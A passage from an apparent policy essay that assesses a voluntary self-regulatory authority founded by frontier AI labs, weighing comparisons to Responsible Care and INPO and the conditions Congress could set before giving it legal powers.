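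This looks more like Responsible Care, whose sponsors never expelled a chemical company for breaking its codes, than like the nuclear industry's INPO, which a federal regulator backed. The three founders also compete for the same customers, so a lab that reported a rival's breach could be protecting the public or just trying to delay a competing product. The Authority would need independent investigators to tell the difference.

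The labs have a fair reply to the charge that they are escaping regulation. Stan reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The voluntary White House commitments have also been welcomed by some. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls them a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

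Congress could later give the Authority legal powers, much as Thomas proposes for the Frontier Model Forum. By then the labs would have chosen its first standards, staff and auditors, and legislators would be under pressure to approve what already existed. They could reduce that risk by recognizing the Authority only if it had an independent board and compulsory membership, and if a public agency could overrule it. Unless a law sets these conditions, the companies will write the rules and also decide what happens when a company breaks them.
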